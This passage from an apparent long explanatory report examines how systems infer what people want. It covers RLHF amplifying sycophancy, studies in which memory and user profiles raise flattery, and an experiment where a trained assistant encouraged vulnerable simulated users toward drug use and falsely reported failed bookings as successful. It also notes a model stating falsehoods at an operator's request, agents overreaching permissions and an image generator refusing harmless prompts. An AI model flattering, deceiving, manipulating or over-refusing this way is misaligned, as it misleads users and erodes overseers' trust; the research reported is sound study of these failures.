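Lawmakers have acted without waiting for that proof. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires many companies that set prices with personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", in capital letters. Instacart described its prices as randomly assigned, and such prices would presumably need no notice.

In November 2026 the New York City Council went further and approved a ban on using personal data and algorithms to charge people different prices. *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026) describes New York as the second American city to prohibit the practice. Legislators in other states have backed away from similar bans. In 2025 the sponsors of a Colorado bill withdrew it after industry objected, and California legislators narrowed theirs to grocery stores before its sponsor postponed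 it.

Unlike a ban, a disclosure law works only if shoppers notice the disclosure and can use it. Groundwork Collaborative points out that New York's law doesn't require companies to disclose which data they used or whether it raised or lowered the price. Ruth would see the same notice whether the shop had given her a discount or charged her extra.

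## When assistants learn from approval and remember their users

An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so its makers can't rank its answers by how often people have clicked on them. They usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Like clicks, these judgements are only evidence of what people want, and training can exaggerate them.

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she is thinking of leaving her job to restore old axes for a living, and asks what it thinks. The assistant could call the plan brave, or it could point out that she would have to sell forty axes a month to match her salary. The second answer would probably help her more, but people comparing the two may prefer the first. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or helpfulness. Training on such comparisons can make it much more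 common, even if only a small majority prefers the flattering answer.

### From a small majority to a fixed habit

Developers can't ask people about every answer an assistant might write, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. The standard method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

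P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean that people would split evenly between them. If 60% of people prefer the answer that calls Ruth's plan brave, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The gap in scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from the way it wrote before. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the training works perfectly. With only two possible answers, their result comes to this:

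new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty strength)

If the assistant was equally likely to give the flattering answer or the other one before training, and the penalty strength is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives the flattering answer 98% of the time. The table shows how this percentage depends on the penalty strength and the starting odds.

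| Penalty strength | Flattering answers, starting from 50% | Flattering answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |

With a penalty of 1, an assistant that starts out flattering half the time ends up flattering exactly as often as people prefer it to. With a weaker penalty, it gives the majority's preferred answer more often than the majority's share, and the 40% who prefer the blunt answer almost never get it. An assistant that rarely flattered anyone at first is harder to shift toward flattery, but its rate can still rise from 1% to 37%.

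This process doesn't always start when most people prefer flattery. When an assistant could give many different answers, the average gap in reward between flattering and blunt ones depends on the logarithm of the odds in each comparison, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 55% of people prefer the flattering answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth it urges Ruth to remortgage her house and 99% reject it. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.28. The reward model then gives blunt answers higher rewards on average, and light training would make flattery rarer.

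### How much do people reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. They then had a program write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, having more answers to choose from made the program agree with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

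In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of comparisons judged by people.

| Collection | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
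| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The 60% in Ruth's example is therefore realistic for some data. But much of this preference is harmless, because the gap was often largest when the user was right. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answers by 23.4 percentage points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable ones.

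Shapira and colleagues offer a conjecture that could help explain the difference. People who judge answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena's voters do, may reward an answer for matching their own mistaken belief, whereas an independent judge has less reason to. The collections differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't properly test the conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train assistants on the three collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

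One proposed remedy is to have another AI model, instead of people, judge the answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, since such a judge needn't inherit people's biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the judge can acquire the same bias from the criteria. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

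They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap is small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce a gap. Training on 20 randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

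### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's fullest account, says the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday the 25th. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

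OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's account doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how adding a signal could do this. Say the main signal scores the blunt answer 0.30 higher than the flattering one, the penalty strength is 0.1, and the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer. Training on that signal alone leaves the assistant flattering people about 5% of the time. If thumbs ratings then score the flattering answer 0.41 higher and the two signals count equally, the average favours flattery by 0.055. The assistant now flatters people 63% of the time, even though the main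 signal is unchanged and no one asked for flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, so it isn't certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the episode. OpenAI's account of its tests is firmer. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

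The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and a flattering model does well on these if people approve of flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company's quick reversal also makes the flattery look more like a mistake than a plan. But staff had two conflicting pieces of evidence and chose to believe the one that favoured a popular product.

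OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had observed that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. Ruth, for example, might want encouragement on a day when she has already done the sums.

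### Learning which users to please

An assistant trained on its users' approval might also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds of thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users.

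In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for users tempted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would approve of an answer that encouraged the harmful act. When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sensible advice.

Among 1,000 users, 20 approve of encouragement and 980 approve of caution. An assistant that is always cautious pleases 980, and one that always encourages pleases 20. An assistant that can tell the groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training for approval rewards it for telling them apart. The gameable users' descriptions gave the assistant clues by implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. But Williams and colleagues found the same pattern when the descriptions didn't reveal this, as long as something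 else distinguished the groups.

In another setting, which didn't depend on gullible users, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed these changes. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the assistant lying about the bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking anything, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

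For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try this on real people. They invented users designed to reward bad advice and trained the assistant mainly to win their approval. Companies combine approval with other signals, and nobody knows what share of real users would approve of being encouraged to take drugs. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce targeted harm that average scores don't reveal, but it doesn't show that any public assistant behaves this way.

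They also point out that an assistant normally knows nothing about the paid judges who usually compare answers, so it can learn only what pleases judges in general. But it may know a great deal about a user.

### What memory does to an answer

Many assistants now keep information about their users between conversations. Some put earlier messages in front of the new question. Others extract a short profile, such as "Ruth restores axes, lives alone and is allergic to nuts", and supply that instead. Memory can help, since Ruth won't have to mention her allergy each time she asks for a recipe. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

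Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged that these posters did. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without any history and the change, in percentage points, when the model received a student's conversations or a profile extracted from them.

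| Model | No history | With conversations | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the profile increased sycophancy more than the full conversations did, even though it contained less information. This may be partly because the researchers supplied the profile with a prompt asking the model to personalise its answer. Length alone also had an effect on two models. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro after they read long conversations unrelated to the student.

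Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated some of these causes by testing 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message included a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Across the models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so having a profile there wasn't enough to cause the increase.

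In the same experiment, the models agreed inappropriately 1.5 points less often after a long conversation about mathematics, science and programming than with no history. Placing that conversation between the profile and the message cut the profile's effect from 7 points to about 4. Long personal conversations without a profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points, even when the conversation belonged to a different person.

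These tests mostly concern advice and opinion, while *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests accuracy more directly. It builds conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about a question with a known answer, then measures how far the assistant later departs from the correct answer. Across three memory systems and five models, assistants with memory were more sycophantic than those that reread the old conversations, and the step that extracts memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase.

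That result fits the large effect of profiles in the other two studies. One likely reason is that summaries drop context. Suppose Ruth once said she had heard that vinegar was safe to leave on steel overnight, and the assistant explained that it could damage an axe head. If the memory keeps only "Ruth cleans axes with vinegar overnight", the next answer starts from her mistake without the correction. Memory designers might avoid this by storing the correction too, or by leaving out beliefs irrelevant to the question.

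Deciding which remembered details are irrelevant to a question is the difficult part. *PersistBench* (2026) defines sycophancy caused by memory using questions that call for a neutral, factual answer, independent of the user's beliefs or attributes. Personal information can only do harm or make no difference on such questions, so a test built from them doesn't measure whether an assistant uses that information when it should, such as remembering an allergy when suggesting a recipe. *OP-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of faults, including always taking the user's side in a moral dilemma and confirming a memory that the assistant never stored. If Ruth asks, "Remember when I told you my sister agreed with the plan?" and the assistant has no such memory, it shouldn't say yes to please her.

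### Guesses about who is asking

A model can also infer things that a user never told it. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe students' politics and personalities from two weeks of chat, and the students judged the descriptions. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The models abstained far more often on politics than on personality, probably because questions about coursework and cooking reveal little about how someone votes.

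The models then explained possible government policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The history alone made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the students' views. But when a model had guessed those views correctly, its explanations moved towards them by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Unlike many of the faults in feeds and shops, this slant did not come from wrong guesses about users.

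Whether that slant is a distortion depends on what the student wants from the answer. A student looking for policies to support might welcome it. A student who wanted to know what governments can do about immigration would get an incomplete answer, and might not notice because it would sound like common sense to her.

A guess about a user's education could cause a different problem. If an assistant infers from Ruth's spelling that she left school early, it might simplify an explanation of business tax and leave out an allowance she could claim. She would have no way of knowing that someone else had received a fuller answer. Researchers could detect this by sending the same question with user histories that differ only in signs of schooling, then comparing the facts in the answers. Jain and colleagues checked two other traits, gender and political leaning, and found that neither was associated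 with a significant change in sycophancy. But their study had 38 students, so it could have missed a modest difference, and a measure of agreement wouldn't detect stereotyped or incomplete answers.

The wording of a single message also affects how readily a model agrees. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models with no user history agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled the user was unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of those that invited it. Assistants may therefore fail to challenge the people who are least likely to check a claim elsewhere.

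### How newer models score

Sycophancy varies so much between models that developers evidently have some control over it. When the 14 models had no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, and some Claude models were close to zero. In the study of students, memory didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, but it did make the older GPT 4.1 Mini more so.

A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because the measure counts only failures to challenge a doubtful claim. An assistant that contradicted everyone would score a perfect 0%. But an assistant that discourages Ruth from pursuing a sound plan serves her no better than one that praises a bad plan. Companies have started to watch for this fault too. Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

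Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a related problem. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with a system prompt that asks it to state something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. That prompt is usually written by a company building a product on the model, so the model is deferring to an operator rather than flattering a user, but the user may still get a false answer.

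OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant. Long conversations are a better test than single answers because an assistant may give in only after a user has pressed it several times. Both companies compare their models mainly with their own earlier ones, and OpenAI warns that its scores are generally not comparable from one report to the next. A buyer therefore can't use these reports to tell whether Astra or Fable 5.1 flatters people more. The 14-model comparison could answer that question if someone repeated it with the newer models and added claims that the assistant should agree with.

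## When a system acts on its guess without asking

An assistant that flatters Ruth about her axe business still leaves the decision to her. Other systems act on what they infer, for example by switching off a light, changing a request before carrying it out, or buying a television. When one of these systems is wrong, Ruth has to undo what it did, if she can, whereas she could have ignored a bad suggestion.

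### When asking is worth the trouble

A system should ask before acting when:

(chance of being wrong) × (loss if wrong) > cost of asking

Suppose a shopping agent is 95% sure which sanding belts fit Ruth's grinder, and she values the time it takes to answer a question at $1. If the wrong belts would cost her $40, the expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × $40 = $2, so the agent should ask. If they would cost her $5, the expected loss is 25 cents, so it can order them without asking. At this level of confidence, asking is worthwhile only when a wrong order would cost her more than $20.

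The rule assumes that Ruth's answer would settle the matter. If she doesn't know the belt size either, asking her costs a dollar and doesn't prevent a mistake. *Paying to Know* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hypothetical shopping agents that buy product information. An agent stops its research when the next fact is worth less than its price, or less than "the cost of bothering a human".

If the errors are independent, twenty guesses made with 95% confidence are all correct only 36% of the time. With $5 at stake on each guess, the expected loss is $5, while asking twenty separate questions would cost $20. But Ruth could probably check one list of all twenty items for a dollar or two, so the agent should show her the list before it pays. The errors may not be independent, since an agent with the wrong grinder on file could get every belt wrong.

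An overconfident system asks too rarely. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. A $10 mistake then has an expected loss of $2, but the agent calculates 50 cents and goes ahead. If avoiding a question is worth $1, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would lose more than $5, yet it asks only when the loss would exceed $20. It may not discover this from experience, because people often keep a wrong item that isn't worth returning.

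A well-calibrated system can also ask too rarely if someone else bears the loss from its mistakes. Suppose a shop runs the agent, and a wrong order costs Ruth $40 but the shop only $5. Using its own loss, the shop calculates an expected loss of only 25 cents and doesn't ask. Asking might also lose the shop a sale, since Ruth could realise she already has enough belts.

### Alexa's hunches

In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches in the United States, a feature that let its voice assistant, Alexa, guess what users wanted and ask before acting. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* explains that if someone said "Goodnight" while a light was on, Alexa would offer to turn it off, and the person had to agree aloud or tap a notification. Grossman's *Coming Soon* (2020) announced that Alexa would soon be able to act on hunches about lights, thermostats, water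 heaters and robot vacuums without asking. Customers could choose this option by December, according to Grossman's *Now Available* (2020).

Alexa's suggestions are on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, but customers choose separately whether to allow automatic action. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* lists lights, plugs and switches among the devices they can include. Alexa can then act while customers are away or asleep, when a question would bother them most but they are also least likely to notice a mistake.

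For a hallway light, the rule favours acting, because the user can undo a mistake by pressing a switch. A smart plug is harder to judge, because it might power a lamp or the heater in a fish tank. Alexa could be equally confident that the user wants either one off, but wrongly turning off the heater could kill the fish. The system needs information about what is plugged in as well as how often its guesses are right.

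Amazon has also used weaker evidence of what people want. A feature it announced in 2021 uses ultrasound to detect someone entering a room and can then turn on lights, music or the television. In an interview reported in *As Amazon's Alexa becomes more proactive, it's only a matter of time* (IoT World Today, 2022), the company's devices chief, Dave Limp, used the term "ambient intelligence" for an assistant that recognises a need before anyone asks. Someone who walks into a dark room probably wants a light, but if she has only come in to fetch her glasses, the television would be a nuisance.

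Researchers could count how often people reverse the actions a system takes automatically on its hunches to find out whether those actions help. They would also have to ask people whether they wanted the actions, because the count would miss mistakes that happened while people were asleep and went unnoticed.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to generate images of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google had launched the app's image generator about three weeks earlier. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explaining that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people. He wrote that its users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them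 all to be of one ethnicity.

That is a reasonable guess when a request is vague, but the tuning also affected requests whose historical setting left much less room for choice. Over time, the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create images of any group. The company stopped the model from generating any images of people while it worked on a fix.

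Users saw the pictures but not the tuning behind them, so they couldn't easily tell whether a wrong picture came from a misunderstanding or a policy. The errors also had a common cause, which makes average accuracy a poor guide to any one user's results. Suppose 1% of requests are for historical scenes, and the tuning spoils all of those but no others. The generator is right 99% of the time, but someone who asks for twenty pictures of Vikings gets twenty wrong ones. A system that used the overall figure to decide when to ask for clarification would not ask her.

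### What shopping agents buy

A shopping agent has to make many guesses when its instructions are vague. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied those guesses using a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agents to choose something suitable for "a typical person", then randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. The table shows their estimates for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

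| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising but relied on the shop's endorsement, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. All three also favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price, so a $40 lamp in the top row was about as likely to sell as the same lamp at $20 in the bottom row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of products instead of a web page.

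People also favour products near the top and those with endorsements, and Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers for comparison. But the agents' biases differed between models and could change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

Some of the models' choices were wrong by almost any standard. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. These errors were rarer when the differences were larger. The newest models in the study almost never failed when the researchers specified a budget, colour or brand, so a buyer can avoid some bad guesses by giving clearer instructions.

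Sellers can influence the guesses too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. In three quarters of the tests this made no significant difference, but in one test it raised a phone cover's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points, even though the product and the buyer's wishes hadn't changed.

Those models are now old, but newer tests also found trouble with vague requests. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a simulation by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The eight models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. A rule for when to stop looking is sensible, but the buyer can end up paying more if the agent undervalues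 what it might find.

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of 22 AI buying agents, each of which went on 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Other AI agents played the shoppers and had lists of needs, such as a television that worked with a child's games console and came with a 30-day return period. The shoppers volunteered only some of these needs, so the buying agent had to ask about the rest. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the buying agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two, which used Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse models, 82% of the time. The others often bought the wrong product or failed to suggest anything suitable.

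Real shoppers might reveal more or less than the shoppers in Visa's test did, and they may not know what they need until they see a product. The test is still a fair reason not to let an agent buy an expensive television without showing it to the buyer first.

Clear instructions don't prevent every unwanted purchase. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the investor Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but eggs weren't on the list. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that an agent's explanation can be another guess. Agents can also misjudge what they are allowed to do. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving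 them broader permission than intended.

Roberts reports that it is still unclear who is liable for an agent's rogue purchases. Google's payment protocol records what information each party saw, which can help in a dispute. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Until the law settles who is liable, a company may be able to leave the cost of a wrong guess with the customer, which gives it less reason to ask first.

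### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants, and many people leave no written instructions. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, a relative or other representative who should make the decision the patient would have made. The practical question is who can guess that decision most accurately.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Studies covered in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

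Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule that was based on surveys of Americans and used no information about the individual patient's values. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average.

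High accuracy can hide how little a guesser knows about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing yes for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Across four such scenarios, agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

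A rule based on what most people want has the same weakness. In a survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that withholds treatment from everyone in that condition would be 75% accurate, but it would be wrong for the other quarter, some of whom would die as a result. Measuring only accuracy also treats withholding wanted treatment and giving unwanted treatment as equally bad, and a patient might disagree.

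*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a more detailed predictor that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to traits such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version based on machine learning, which used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built one model from demographic data, one from data likely to be in health records and one from richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. This is good evidence that a predictor could help with decisions about resuscitation, but the study covered only one treatment and relied on what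 people said while they were well.

Some ethicists object that predicting a patient's wishes from statistics about similar people doesn't respect her as an individual, even when the prediction is right. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose answering this objection by training a language model on the patient's own data, such as her writing, but they have not yet completed a detailed prototype. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that writing like a patient is a different task from choosing as she would. The model's output would be reliable if her writing included relevant remarks, such as her views on a treatment, but then her family and doctors could perhaps read those remarks themselves.

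Earp and colleagues answer many of the technical doubts by calling for experiments, but they accept that no test can fully confirm a prediction. A patient who dies can't correct it, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of people who can still speak, but those answers also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences in ways that are hard to predict. Relatives who try to predict a patient's wishes face the same problem as software.

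*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A predictor trained on those orders could mistake distrust of a hospital for a wish for every possible treatment.

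Surrogates seem willing to use a patient preference predictor if they keep control of the decision. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using one. They worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the software would be biased against minorities. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on a guess about her wishes.

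Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that software draft a person's advance instructions while she is still well, so that she can correct and approve them. This would avoid much of the difficulty because doctors would have her own answer instead of a guess, though her views might still change later.

### Training systems to ask

Most systems can ask the user a question when they need to, but ordinary training may discourage it. A judge comparing two replies may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better result later. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to teach models when to ask. Maximillian Chen and colleagues train a model on contrasting actions, such as asking and answering, while Jonathan Berant and colleagues have models practise by talking to each other. Jiale Zhao and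 colleagues use reinforcement learning guided by a written scoring scheme.

These methods need a penalty for bad questions, or a model could learn to ask endlessly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a test that penalises questions that are redundant or don't help distinguish between the things a user might mean. The test also measures how often a model has to be forced to stop asking and answer.

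Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the user's attention questions take. Each question takes 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already answered it. They tested eight models on shopping and customer-service tasks with simulated users who gave details only when asked. The table shows the results when they limited the number of questions.

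| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task score out of 100 | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| No limit | – | 49.4 | 100% |

A one-question limit keeps 86% of the full score, but agents that asked nothing already scored about 35, so the limit removes half of the benefit of asking. The researchers estimate that a three-question limit suits users who would give up more than about two points of the score to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, and that unlimited questions suit everyone else.

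The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while the newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In the shopping task, each simulated shopper held back about seven requirements. Even with no limit on questions, the agents learned only 31% of these requirements, so they needed to ask better questions rather than fewer.

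Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% and lowered the score only slightly. But in the shopping task, the check sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated an option on a product page as something the shopper had already chosen. For example, if a page listed a jacket in green, the check might block the agent from asking whether the shopper wanted green.

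The best policy also depends on how much information people volunteer. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the check raised the score by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't know which is closer to how real customers behave.

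## Criticisms in writing on technology and society

Designers could fix many of the faults in feeds, shops and assistants one product at a time, but some philosophers, anthropologists and essayists object to the whole practice of inferring what people want. Most of their objections would apply even to software that worked exactly as intended. Experiments could test some of their claims, but data alone can't settle what makes a wish someone's own or how people ought to treat one another.

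### Behaviour mistaken for wanting

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, start from the premise that any software learning from behaviour relies on a theory of why people behave as they do. They add that designers usually rely on revealed preference and assume that people benefit from getting what they choose. But psychologists have spent five decades documenting choices that result from haste, habit or how the options are presented. Software that learns from such choices will record the effects of haste as preferences. Removing the profit motive won't correct this, since governments and non-profits have had similar trouble.

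Suppose people save more for retirement when an employer automatically takes the money from future pay rises than from their current pay. Separate programs trained on each scheme would draw opposite conclusions about whether people like to save, even if everyone wanted the same thing. Similarly, a news reader may care about the economy but read the sports pages because she is tired after work, or because she doubts she would understand an article about interest rates. Her reading history would look the same if she simply preferred sport.

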